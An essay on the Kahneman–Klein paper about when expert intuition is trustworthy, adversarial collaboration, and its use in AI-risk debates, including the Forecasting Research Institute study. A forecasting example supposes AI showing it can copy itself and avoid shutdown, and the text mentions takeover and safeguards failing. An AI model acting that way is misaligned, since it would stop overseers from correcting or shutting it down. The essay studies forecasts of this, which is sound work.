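# The Kahneman–Klein collaboration on expert intuition and the disagreement over AI risk

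## When expert intuition can be trusted: the 2009 paper

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years together trying to work out when the intuitions of professionals deserve trust. Their collaboration ended in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, subtitled "A Failure to Disagree". The two came from opposing research traditions. Kahneman, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, worked in heuristics and biases, which studies systematic errors of judgment. Klein belongs to naturalistic decision making, which studies how experienced people decide well in the field.

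In their 2009 paper, Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment and a real chance to learn its regularities. People who disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have since used the paper as a model of how opponents can work together, and as a test of whether anyone's judgment about such a catastrophe can count as expert. For both uses, it matters what Kahneman and Klein claimed and which judgments they meant.

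### Fire commanders and officer candidates

Klein's example was the fire commander. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about one unusual incident. The interviews covered 156 moments when the commander could have acted differently. The team had expected commanders short of time to narrow the choice to two options and compare them. They found evidence of any comparison in fewer than 12 percent of the cases. In over 80 percent, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew from experience what to do.

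After recognition brings an action to mind, the commander imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work in this building with this fire. If it would, the commander gives the order. If there is a problem, the commander tries to fix it, and turns to the next most plausible action only if that fails. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

This evidence depends on what commanders remembered, and Klein and colleagues knew that people don't always report their own thinking accurately. They tried to bias the interviews toward finding deliberate choices by first asking officers whether they had weighed options, and looking for other explanations only when an officer couldn't describe doing so. A larger gap is that the interviews show how commanders decide but not how often they decide well. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly judge that by asking colleagues. If other firefighters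 agree that a fire would have spread less with a certain captain in charge, the researchers count that captain as an expert.

Kahneman's example was a failure of his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, he helped assess candidates for officer training. Kahneman (2011), in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, describes one of the tests, in which eight strangers, with their badges of rank removed, had to carry a long log to a six-foot wall and all get over without the men or the log touching it. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked and who gave up, and felt they were seeing each man's true nature. They made their forecasts easily and seldom doubted them. Every few months they compared the forecasts with the judgments of commanders at the training school, and every time the forecasts were only slightly better than blind guesses. Yet the assessors felt just as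 sure about the next batch of candidates, an effect Kahneman called the illusion of validity.

A book he read in 1955 helped him make sense of it. In it, the psychologist Paul Meehl had gathered about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd single out Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them as crucial. A clinician may be very good at noticing things about a patient and still be worse than an equation at combining them.

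A 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg helped explain why people are so bad at combining evidence. He asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the eleven scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that approximated the weight the clinician gave to each scale. When he tested both on new cases, the equation almost always did better than the clinician, even though it had no knowledge that the clinician lacked. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation, that people are inconsistent. They often give different answers when shown the same case twice, while an equation always gives the same one.

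Meehl's findings don't contradict Klein's. Part of the old disagreement was about which standard to judge professionals by. Klein's tradition compares them with the best in their profession, while Kahneman's prefers to compare them with the best possible use of the available information, which is much harder to match. An experienced clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than a formula.

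### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept a definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters in the 1970s. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. He and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. A small child who tells a dog from a cat is doing the same sort of thing and, like the chess master, cannot explain how.

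Two conditions follow from defining intuition as recognition. First, the situation must contain some feature that actually correlates with what the person is trying to judge. Second, the person must have encountered that feature, and seen what followed, often enough to remember the connection.

Kahneman and Klein call the first condition validity. An environment has high validity if objectively identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions. The expert need not be able to name the cues. The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. They argue that without that practice, a correct intuition could only be a lucky accident.

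### Nurses, gamblers and auditors

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked such nurses how they did it, the nurses at first could not say. The researchers then asked about particular incidents and identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and wrote a training programme for new nurses. So the cues were real, and these nurses see enough sick infants to learn them.

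An environment can be valid and still very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as valid, even though the best player at the table loses many hands, because some bets are reliably better than others and a player can get better at finding them with practice. More surprisingly, they count warfare as valid for the same reason.

Stock pickers cannot develop reliable intuition, however much experience they have. If public information showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have bid up the price, so there is no cue left for the trader to learn. Kahneman once checked this using eight years of records for some 25 wealth advisers at one firm, which paid bonuses based on their performance rankings. If some advisers were more skilled than others, roughly the same people should have come out near the top each year. He correlated the rankings for every pair of years, 28 pairs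 in all, and the average correlation was .01.

A financial analyst may be quite good at judging whether a company will sell its products but poor at judging whether its shares are too cheap, even though the two tasks draw on the same knowledge and probably feel much the same. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule among professionals. They took the idea from a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who had sorted occupations by whether their experienced members showed real skill. He found it in livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, but not in stockbrokers, court judges or intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor, for example, can be expert on hard data such as accounts receivable and much weaker on softer matters such as signs of fraud.

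Kahneman and Klein worry about different kinds of fractionation. Klein worries about experts who do their usual job in an unusual situation, such as firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. Kahneman worries about professionals who apply their knowledge to a purpose it does not serve. Typically, they have grown confident from plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, and then make long-term judgments, where the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

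### The physician who was always right

The most awkward case for the two conditions is that of a doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century, who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He examined patients' tongues by looking at them and feeling them with his fingers, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His forecasts came true because he was infecting people with typhoid. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgment, took the story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas and used it to introduce the term "wicked" for settings where experience teaches the wrong lessons.

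A good record does not prove that the first condition, validity, holds. The doctor's record was perfect, and he can appear to meet both conditions because his cue preceded the disease very regularly and he soon found out whether he had been right. But Kahneman and Klein define validity as the causal as well as the statistical structure of an environment, and the look of the tongue was not what linked his forecasts to the fever. This explanation seems correct, though they do not spell it out.

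Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, later made the idea more precise. They compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person applies what was learned. Their example is a personnel manager who hires people by a test score. The environment is kind if past and present applicants are alike and the score predicts performance, even roughly, as long as the errors are random. It is wicked if the mismatch between the settings is systematic. For example, the manager may have seen only the work of people who passed the test, or the pool of applicants may have changed without the manager noticing. Those who passed may also have done well because they got the best mentors, in which case the manager's decision helped produce the outcome it predicted, as in the typhoid case.

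A single scale from low to high validity tends to hide the difference between kind and wicked environments. People may predict worse in a very noisy kind environment than in a mildly wicked one. But when the setting where they learned differs systematically from the one where they make predictions, more experience may not help at all. Environments that change over time are usually wicked on this account, unless people can learn the pattern of change from the past, as they do with the seasons. Kahneman and Klein could accept all of this, since they borrow Hogarth's term and their definition already requires stable relationships. Hogarth and colleagues add a practical check that the 2009 paper lacks, which is to ask whether the setting where someone acquired an intuition resembles the one where they are now using it.

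### Why long-term political forecasts scored zero

Kahneman and Klein write that long-term forecasts of political events, like stock picking, take place "to a good approximation" in a zero-validity environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable.

Their evidence was a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) summarises the study. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war. A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided the probability among them. Jason Collins writes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that the experts barely beat a strategy of giving each outcome a one-third probability. Neither years of experience nor predicting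 within their own field made a difference to their accuracy.

Kahneman and Klein infer from the consistency of this failure that the problem is the environment, not the experts, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. They ask the reader to suppose that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. The sex of an embryo is close to a coin toss, and no expert on Germany, Russia or China in the 1880s could have predicted it or worked out its consequences.

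The thought experiment is more convincing than the inference. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), objected that Tetlock had picked difficult and controversial questions and left out those that experts would find too easy to bother with. If so, Tetlock's result covers only matters on which experts disagree. Robin Hanson, another economist, replied that this was a fine hypothesis and that he hoped someone would test it. According to Collins's *Why prediction is pointless* (2016), even the "radical skeptics" Tetlock discusses, who think the world unpredictable, admit that some predictions are easy and that it took no expertise to know that war would not break out in Scandinavia in the 1990s.

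A second difficulty is that, in Tetlock's own results, simple rules that projected the recent past into the future did better than the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models did much better, as Collins reports. A formula can beat chance only if the environment contains some regularity. By Kahneman and Klein's definitions, at least some of these questions therefore have low validity rather than zero validity.

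Between 2011 and 2013 the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions on world affairs, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team. Each year they grouped the top 2 percent of their forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". Some colleagues thought these forecasters had been lucky and predicted that they would soon fall back to the average. Tetlock and colleagues report that they did not fall back at all. Kahneman had looked for the same persistence among the wealth advisers, as a sign of skill, and had not found it. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that the 2005 study was not designed to get the best out of its experts, who were anonymous and had no competition to win.

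One can defend the 2009 verdict against all this, because it was about long-term forecasts, and a tournament that lasts two or three years can only score questions that resolve in that time. The superforecasters also worked deliberately and in teams, and some had training in avoiding biases, so their success is not really evidence about intuition. Still, one group of experts failing at a task looks like weak evidence that the task is impossible when other people who were trained and scored have done well at a shorter version of it. The case for zero validity over decades has to rest mainly on the argument about Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

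### Confidence

Kahneman and Klein conclude that experts cannot tell a skilled intuition from a hunch by how it feels. When people lack skill, an answer still comes to mind in the same way. In the paper's example, the reader guesses the final college grades of Julie, a student who could read fluently at the age of four. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question, how precocious Julie was, and converted the answer into a grade. Precocity is only weakly related to college grades, but people cannot tell from the experience that they have substituted one question for the other.

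People's confidence in a judgment comes largely from how coherent the story behind it is. Thin evidence that all points the same way therefore produces too much confidence, as it did in the exercise with the log and the wall. Learning the statistics does not remove this overconfidence. Kahneman knew that his forecasts were nearly worthless and still felt sure of each one.

Klein fairly objected that the experts he studies seem to know their limits. Weather forecasters and structural engineers commonly refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and a good physician notices when a case fits no familiar pattern. Kahneman and Klein account for this by distinguishing between recognizing an unusual case and evaluating one's own intuitions. A physician who finds a case strange is noticing something about the patient, and that can be a skill like any other. Telling one's own good intuitions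 from bad ones would take a similar skill directed inward, which people do not appear to have. Standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for errors probably also help engineers and forecasters. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring how sure the expert sounds and looking at the environment and the expert's history of learning in it.

### When formulas do better

By 2000, Meehl's 20 studies had grown to 136, which Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Most came from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the clinician. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the mechanical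 method as almost invariably equal or superior. That is accurate for 128 of the 136 studies, including the 65 that showed no difference.

Kahneman, writing with Klein, rejects the view that such figures prove human ineptitude, though heuristics-and-biases researchers like to cite them that way. The studies mostly concern noisy, complex situations in which the formulas were also often wrong, though less often than people. They contain no clear instance of clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula picked up. People generally find strong cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas do better with weak cues because statistical analysis is better at detecting them and an equation applies them the same way every time. In lending, for example, few borrowers default and the signs are faint, and lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgment with formulas, which are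 faster, cheaper and fairer.

Formulas also win at the opposite extreme, where the environment is so predictable that a person's only way to fail is to stop paying attention. The automatic trains at airports belong here. Between the two extremes there is room for human skill, and the requirements for building a formula at all are strict. Kahneman and Klein list five:

1. confidence that the list of variables is adequate;
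2. a reliable and measurable criterion, so that one can tell whether a prediction came true;
3. a body of similar cases;
4. benefits that justify the cost of building the formula;
5. a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete.

A person still has to supervise the formula and watch for changes in the environment, which is hard because people grow passive when a machine is in charge. When there are no similar cases and no feedback, people can neither build a formula nor learn an intuition.

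### What the conditions cover

The two conditions are for trusting intuitive judgments, which come to mind unbidden. Kahneman and Klein contrast these with deliberate work such as a calculation, and they offer no test for an explicit argument that a reader can check step by step. Their own examples are not always clearly one or the other. When one of Tetlock's experts gave an election result a 60 percent chance, the estimate may have been a hunch or the result of long reasoning, though Collins suspects that many of the answers were given without much thought.

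High validity is necessary for skill but not sufficient. People also need practice, good feedback and some talent, and even then they can go wrong. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed but were too easily impressed by how a player looked. Even when the conditions are met, one still needs a track record to find out whether a given person is skilled. When they aren't met, an intuition can still be right by luck, and a few lucky successes can easily make someone overconfident.

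Kahneman and Klein do not say how much validity is enough. In a later joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but are far above the hopeless cases, so executives should listen to their intuitions and then examine them. Kahneman was warier. He would trust an expert on something the expert had dealt with many times, such as a surgeon on a common operation, but much less on a problem that is unique or nearly so. They also disagreed about checklists. Kahneman wanted them most where validity is low, to curb overconfidence, while Klein thought that only an expert can tell in those situations whether the conditions on the list apply. Although they agreed on the two conditions for trusting intuition, they gave different advice about unfamiliar problems with moderate validity.

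## Adversarial collaboration as a method

Kahneman and Klein wrote their 2009 paper using what Kahneman called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about a scientific question agree to work on it together. He had promoted the method for years. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he says its aim is a joint truth, which the opponents may reach "either by experimentation or by discussion".

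Kahneman wanted adversarial collaboration to replace the usual published debate, in which one scholar writes a critique, the target replies and the critic answers the reply. He called this "angry science". Critics tend to attack the weakest argument in a caricature of the other side's position, and hardly anyone concedes a point. Peer review is usually more polite, but reviewers normally see a study after the data are in, when it is too late to change the design. Adversarial collaborators have to agree on the design first, which is why *Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) proposes building the method into peer review. Contestants in a forecasting tournament, like the one that produced the superforecasters, don't have to agree with each other. The organisers score everyone's answers, which shows who was more accurate but not why people disagreed.

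In an interview with Big Think, Kahneman described two forms of the method. One is a joint test, in which the opponents design an experiment whose result should reduce their differences. The other is a joint statement, an article in which they first establish what they agree on and then what they disagree on. The 2009 paper is a joint statement. Kahneman developed the method's formal rules through joint tests, and most of the evidence about how well it works also comes from them.

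### The Linda experiments

Kahneman first tried a joint test in about 1980 with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect, so he designed experiments, and she agreed beforehand that the results he expected would contradict her theory. When the results came out as he had predicted, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why they fitted her theory. He did the same when she designed a test of his view and got the result she expected. Kahneman named this the "15 IQ point benefit" because each of them seemed to become that much cleverer when faced with an unwelcome result.

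His explanation is that people normally reason forward, from a theory to its predictions. To reach a result the theory does not predict, they need an extra assumption, which is hard to think of in advance. So they concede, provisionally, that such a result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can much more easily work backward from it to a slightly amended theory.

Kahneman later took part in a tenser joint test with Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist who had challenged one of Kahneman's best-known findings. Participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky believed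 that people were judging how closely Linda resembled a type.

The mistake also appeared when they asked how many women like Linda fitted each description, as long as different people judged the two descriptions. Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean both groups added together, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which rules out that reading. Hertwig predicted that the mistake would disappear with the new wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

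*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments, for which Barbara Mellers was the arbiter and collected the data. In the first, participants estimated on average that about 25 in 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, but about 40 were feminist bank tellers, whichever wording they saw. Hertwig used his turn to remove an unrelated category, high school teachers, that each participant had also judged. With his wording, the estimate for feminist bank tellers was now 22, against 21 for bank tellers, while the old wording still produced a higher estimate, 30. This completely surprised Kahneman, who used his own turn to give participants five unrelated categories. With both wordings, participants again made the mistake of estimating more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers.

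Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people could avoid the mistake in some conditions he had not foreseen. But Kahneman thought the experiments had refuted the ambiguity explanation, while Hertwig thought it still accounted for the results of the second. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study with 1,032 participants and found no support for the ambiguity explanation. However, FORRT, which keeps a register of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed because a second character, James, produced no effect.

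### The protocol

Kahneman had drafted a protocol for such projects, and the three revised it after their own difficulties. It has eight steps:

1. Before writing a critique of a paper, or running an experiment to refute it, consider proposing joint research. If the differences are deep, ask a trusted colleague to be the arbiter, who coordinates the work, referees disagreements and collects the data.
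2. Agree on a first study that gives the opposing claims an informative test. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and explains in advance how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter records all this.
3. If the two sides disagree about unpublished data, include a replication in the first study.
4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more experiment afterwards.
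5. Agree to publish a single article with everyone as an author. If serious disagreements remain, each side writes its own discussion, to a length fixed beforehand.
6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the freedom to publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
7. Work quickly and to agreed deadlines, since delay is likely to breed discord.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn editors that the participants may be unable to make major revisions.

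Much of this procedure deals with people's ability to explain away results once they have seen them. The arbiter's record prevents arguments about what someone conceded before the data came in. The additional experiments let people test explanations they think of only afterwards.

Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new. Four months later they apologised in an erratum, after Edwin Locke told them that he and two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, had published a similar collaboration in 1988. Kahneman named the method and wrote its rules, but he was not the first to use it.

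### How Kahneman and Klein worked

Kahneman and Klein did not use most of this procedure. They ran no new experiment and named no arbiter. They did not use the term "adversarial collaboration" in their paper, though both used it later. In his lecture, Kahneman describes the work with Klein as his most satisfying experience of the method. In *Conversations With Kahneman*, a memoir written after Kahneman died in 2024, Klein says that Kahneman invited him precisely because they were adversaries.

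Kahneman and Klein began in 2004, and Klein remembers about six years of active work. At first each tried to persuade the other, but they soon decided that this was fruitless. People in both camps objected to the project. They had no arbiter, so they relied a good deal on trust. Klein recalls that whenever Kahneman revised a draft, he pointed out any change that Klein might dislike. Once, when Klein thought they were nearly finished, Kahneman opened the door and said that he was feeling mischievous and wanted to make major changes.

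Kahneman and Klein converged largely because they had been generalising from different professions. Klein was thinking of people such as firefighters and diagnosticians, and Kahneman of finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts. They see no logical inconsistency between the skill that one tradition had observed and the failures that the other had, only between the generalisations about experts as a whole that these observations suggested. Once they had stated the conditions in which skill develops, each could keep all his evidence and give up only the generalisation. This probably made agreement much easier than it would be for opponents who disagree about a single case, where stating such conditions cannot show that both were right.

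Even so, Klein finds the subtitle, "A Failure to Disagree", somewhat misleading, "because we disagreed all the time". Kahneman had pushed hard for it, yet he too said in his lecture that they "did not really agree". He remained critical of expert intuition, while Klein still admired it. In the paper they call their sharpest differences "emotional rather than intellectual". Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident pseudo-experts exposed, while Klein enjoys hearing about cases where bureaucratic procedures fail. Klein also still disliked talk of "bias", and Kahneman teased him about it in an introduction to Klein (2011), in *Insight*, writing that Klein was somewhat biased towards raw intuition and disliked the word.

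Some of these differences seem more than "emotional," because they led to conflicting advice. In their interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman and Klein disagreed about checklists, executives' intuitions, and when in a decision to consult intuition. Kahneman would postpone it as long as possible. For example, a company that names a price early when considering an acquisition will give that number too much weight. Klein replied that people need quick judgments to tell which information is relevant, and that techniques for preventing errors can also prevent insights.

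Kahneman and Klein both recommended Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman guessed that this seldom stops a plan but usually improves it. The exercise addresses Kahneman's concern about overconfidence by drawing on the decision makers' own knowledge, which Klein values.

### How often opponents change their minds

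In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants in joint tests what they thought of the experience. They searched for projects that had produced new empirical findings, which excludes joint statements like the 2009 paper, and contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects took part. Most filled in a ten-question survey, and the rest gave interviews.

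One question was whether either side had changed its beliefs by the end. Of the 29 people who answered, ten (about 34 percent) reported some change, seven (24 percent) reported none, and twelve (41 percent) gave a more complicated answer. Some of those twelve said that the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds, or that each theory had evolved a little. One person thought that scientists' prior beliefs were irrelevant to science.

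The 34 percent may include people who answered yes because their opponent had changed their views, so it doesn't measure how many people changed their own minds. Five people complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent, although the results almost certainly favoured one side in some projects. Isch and colleagues suggest that people whose theories did well may have been more willing to reply, or that motivated reasoning persists even in adversarial collaborations.

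Participants were nonetheless pleased with the method. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, though nine of them only in particular circumstances, and none thought the research was worse than their other work. Most found it harder than an ordinary project, but the most common answer about personal conflict was that there had been none. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the study doesn't show how often such projects collapse. Tetlock and Clark also advocate the method. The results are evidence that people who complete a joint test are glad they did, but weaker evidence that joint tests settle disputes.

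Kahneman became more pessimistic about persuasion. He said in his lecture that, to a good first approximation, "people simply don't change their minds about anything that ...". He thought that people believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion, so refuting those reasons has little effect.

Kahneman included himself. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* has a chapter on behavioural priming, the supposed effect that makes people walk more slowly after thinking about old age, for example. When the studies he had cited were largely discredited, he publicly retracted the chapter, yet he could not think of one important opinion he had changed as a result. The Templeton Foundation funded five large collaborations on theories of consciousness, whose participants had to promise to take unwelcome results seriously. Kahneman predicted that they would break the promise.

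Kahneman still recommended the method, mainly because it produces better experiments. Researchers tend to choose experiments that are likely to support their views, often without realising it, whereas an opponent pushes for ones that might contradict them. In all three of Kahneman's joint tests, both sides made wrong predictions. This disappointed him at first, but he later decided it was a good outcome because it exposes the weaknesses of both theories. Other scientists can then see which theory is improving and which one its defenders are merely patching, even if the defenders never see it.

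### A joint statement about AI

In April 2025 two groups published widely read and very different accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change, like that brought by electricity and the internet. That July, one author from each side and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop, where they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

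Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists eleven points of agreement.

The first two concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups broadly expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and both agree that things would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. As with Kahneman and Klein, each side's thesis holds on its own side of a boundary. But Kahneman and Klein largely agreed about which professions fell on which side, whereas the two AI groups disagree about when, if ever, strong AGI will arrive, which was most of their original dispute.

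The three *AI 2027* authors who worked on the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect it soon. They think building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. They also expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Both groups expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but Kapoor and Narayanan think such scores provide little information about how easily AI could take over the work itself. The other group considers some of them important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

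The two sides agreed on much of AI policy. Both held that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate the systems, and that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous. They disagreed about how far other safeguards could make up for a failure of alignment, since *AI 2027* predicts that those safeguards will stop working as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

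Opponents can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 it had already made major discoveries in mathematics. Their agreement about the next few years also doesn't help anyone decide between their views. A joint test needs a question on which the two sides predict different results, and the workshop had not produced one. When the statement was published, its authors were still working together on measurements that might distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

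## The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, paid 22 people to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half thought this very unlikely and half thought it a serious danger. FRI wanted to know why they disagreed, and whether any event before 2030 would bring their views closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in December 2025.

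FRI defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

### How the study worked

The skeptics came from a forecasting tournament that FRI had run in 2022. FRI chose eleven people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. For the concerned group, FRI wanted eleven people likely to give more than 10 percent. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

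The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics spent longer partly because FRI gave them extra reading on AI risk and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes together. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would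 be if it happened.

### Estimates before and after

The median skeptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, but the skeptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent.

In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent, said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason. The news probably narrowed the gap at least as much as the debate did.

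The groups also disagreed about the risk of catastrophes short of extinction. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median was 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the skeptics. The skeptics did not find their own numbers reassuring, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Whether the two sides understood each other

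FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments. Some readers had suspected this after the 2022 tournament, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who doubted that many of its participants had encountered the arguments for AI risk before.

At the end of the new study, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did, saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The skeptics knew that their opponents thought alignment technically difficult, progress fast and developers under pressure to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation that the two groups disagree because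 they misunderstand each other's arguments, which seems fair. They also allow that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it.

The concerned group's own list of arguments included the claim that human survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics' version of that list left it out, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum summary. This argument reverses the skeptics' main one. Someone who treats survival as the default multiplies the probabilities of all the steps to extinction and gets a small chance of extinction, while someone who treats extinction as the default does the same with the steps to survival and gets a small chance of survival. The omission may mean that the skeptics understood most of their opponents' reasons without quite seeing why those opponents treated extinction as the default.

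### What the answer to a question is worth

The next explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, learning what had happened should bring their views closer together. To test this, FRI calculated each crux's value of information.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must equal her current 20 percent, because if she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

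FRI measures the size of each change on a logarithmic scale, because it thinks a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. If *p* is the present estimate and *q* the later one, the change is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With logarithms to base 10, this gives about 0.0080 for Alice's move to 28 percent and 0.0027 for her move to 15.7 percent. Weighting these by 35 and 65 percent gives a value of information of 0.0045. The most Alice could learn is whether the catastrophe will happen, which is worth about 0.217 on the same scale. Her crux is therefore worth 2.08 percent of the maximum, comparable to the concerned group's better cruxes.

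Someone at 0.1 percent is already nearly sure of the answer, so even learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen is worth only about 0.0034 to them, less than Alice gets from her one crux. They also can't think it more than 10 percent likely that they will one day give an estimate of 1 percent or higher, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1 percent. So the small updates the skeptics expected are not in themselves a sign of stubbornness. As a share of the maximum possible value, the skeptics' personal best cruxes were worth more than the concerned group's, with a median of 9.5 percent compared with 5.3 percent.

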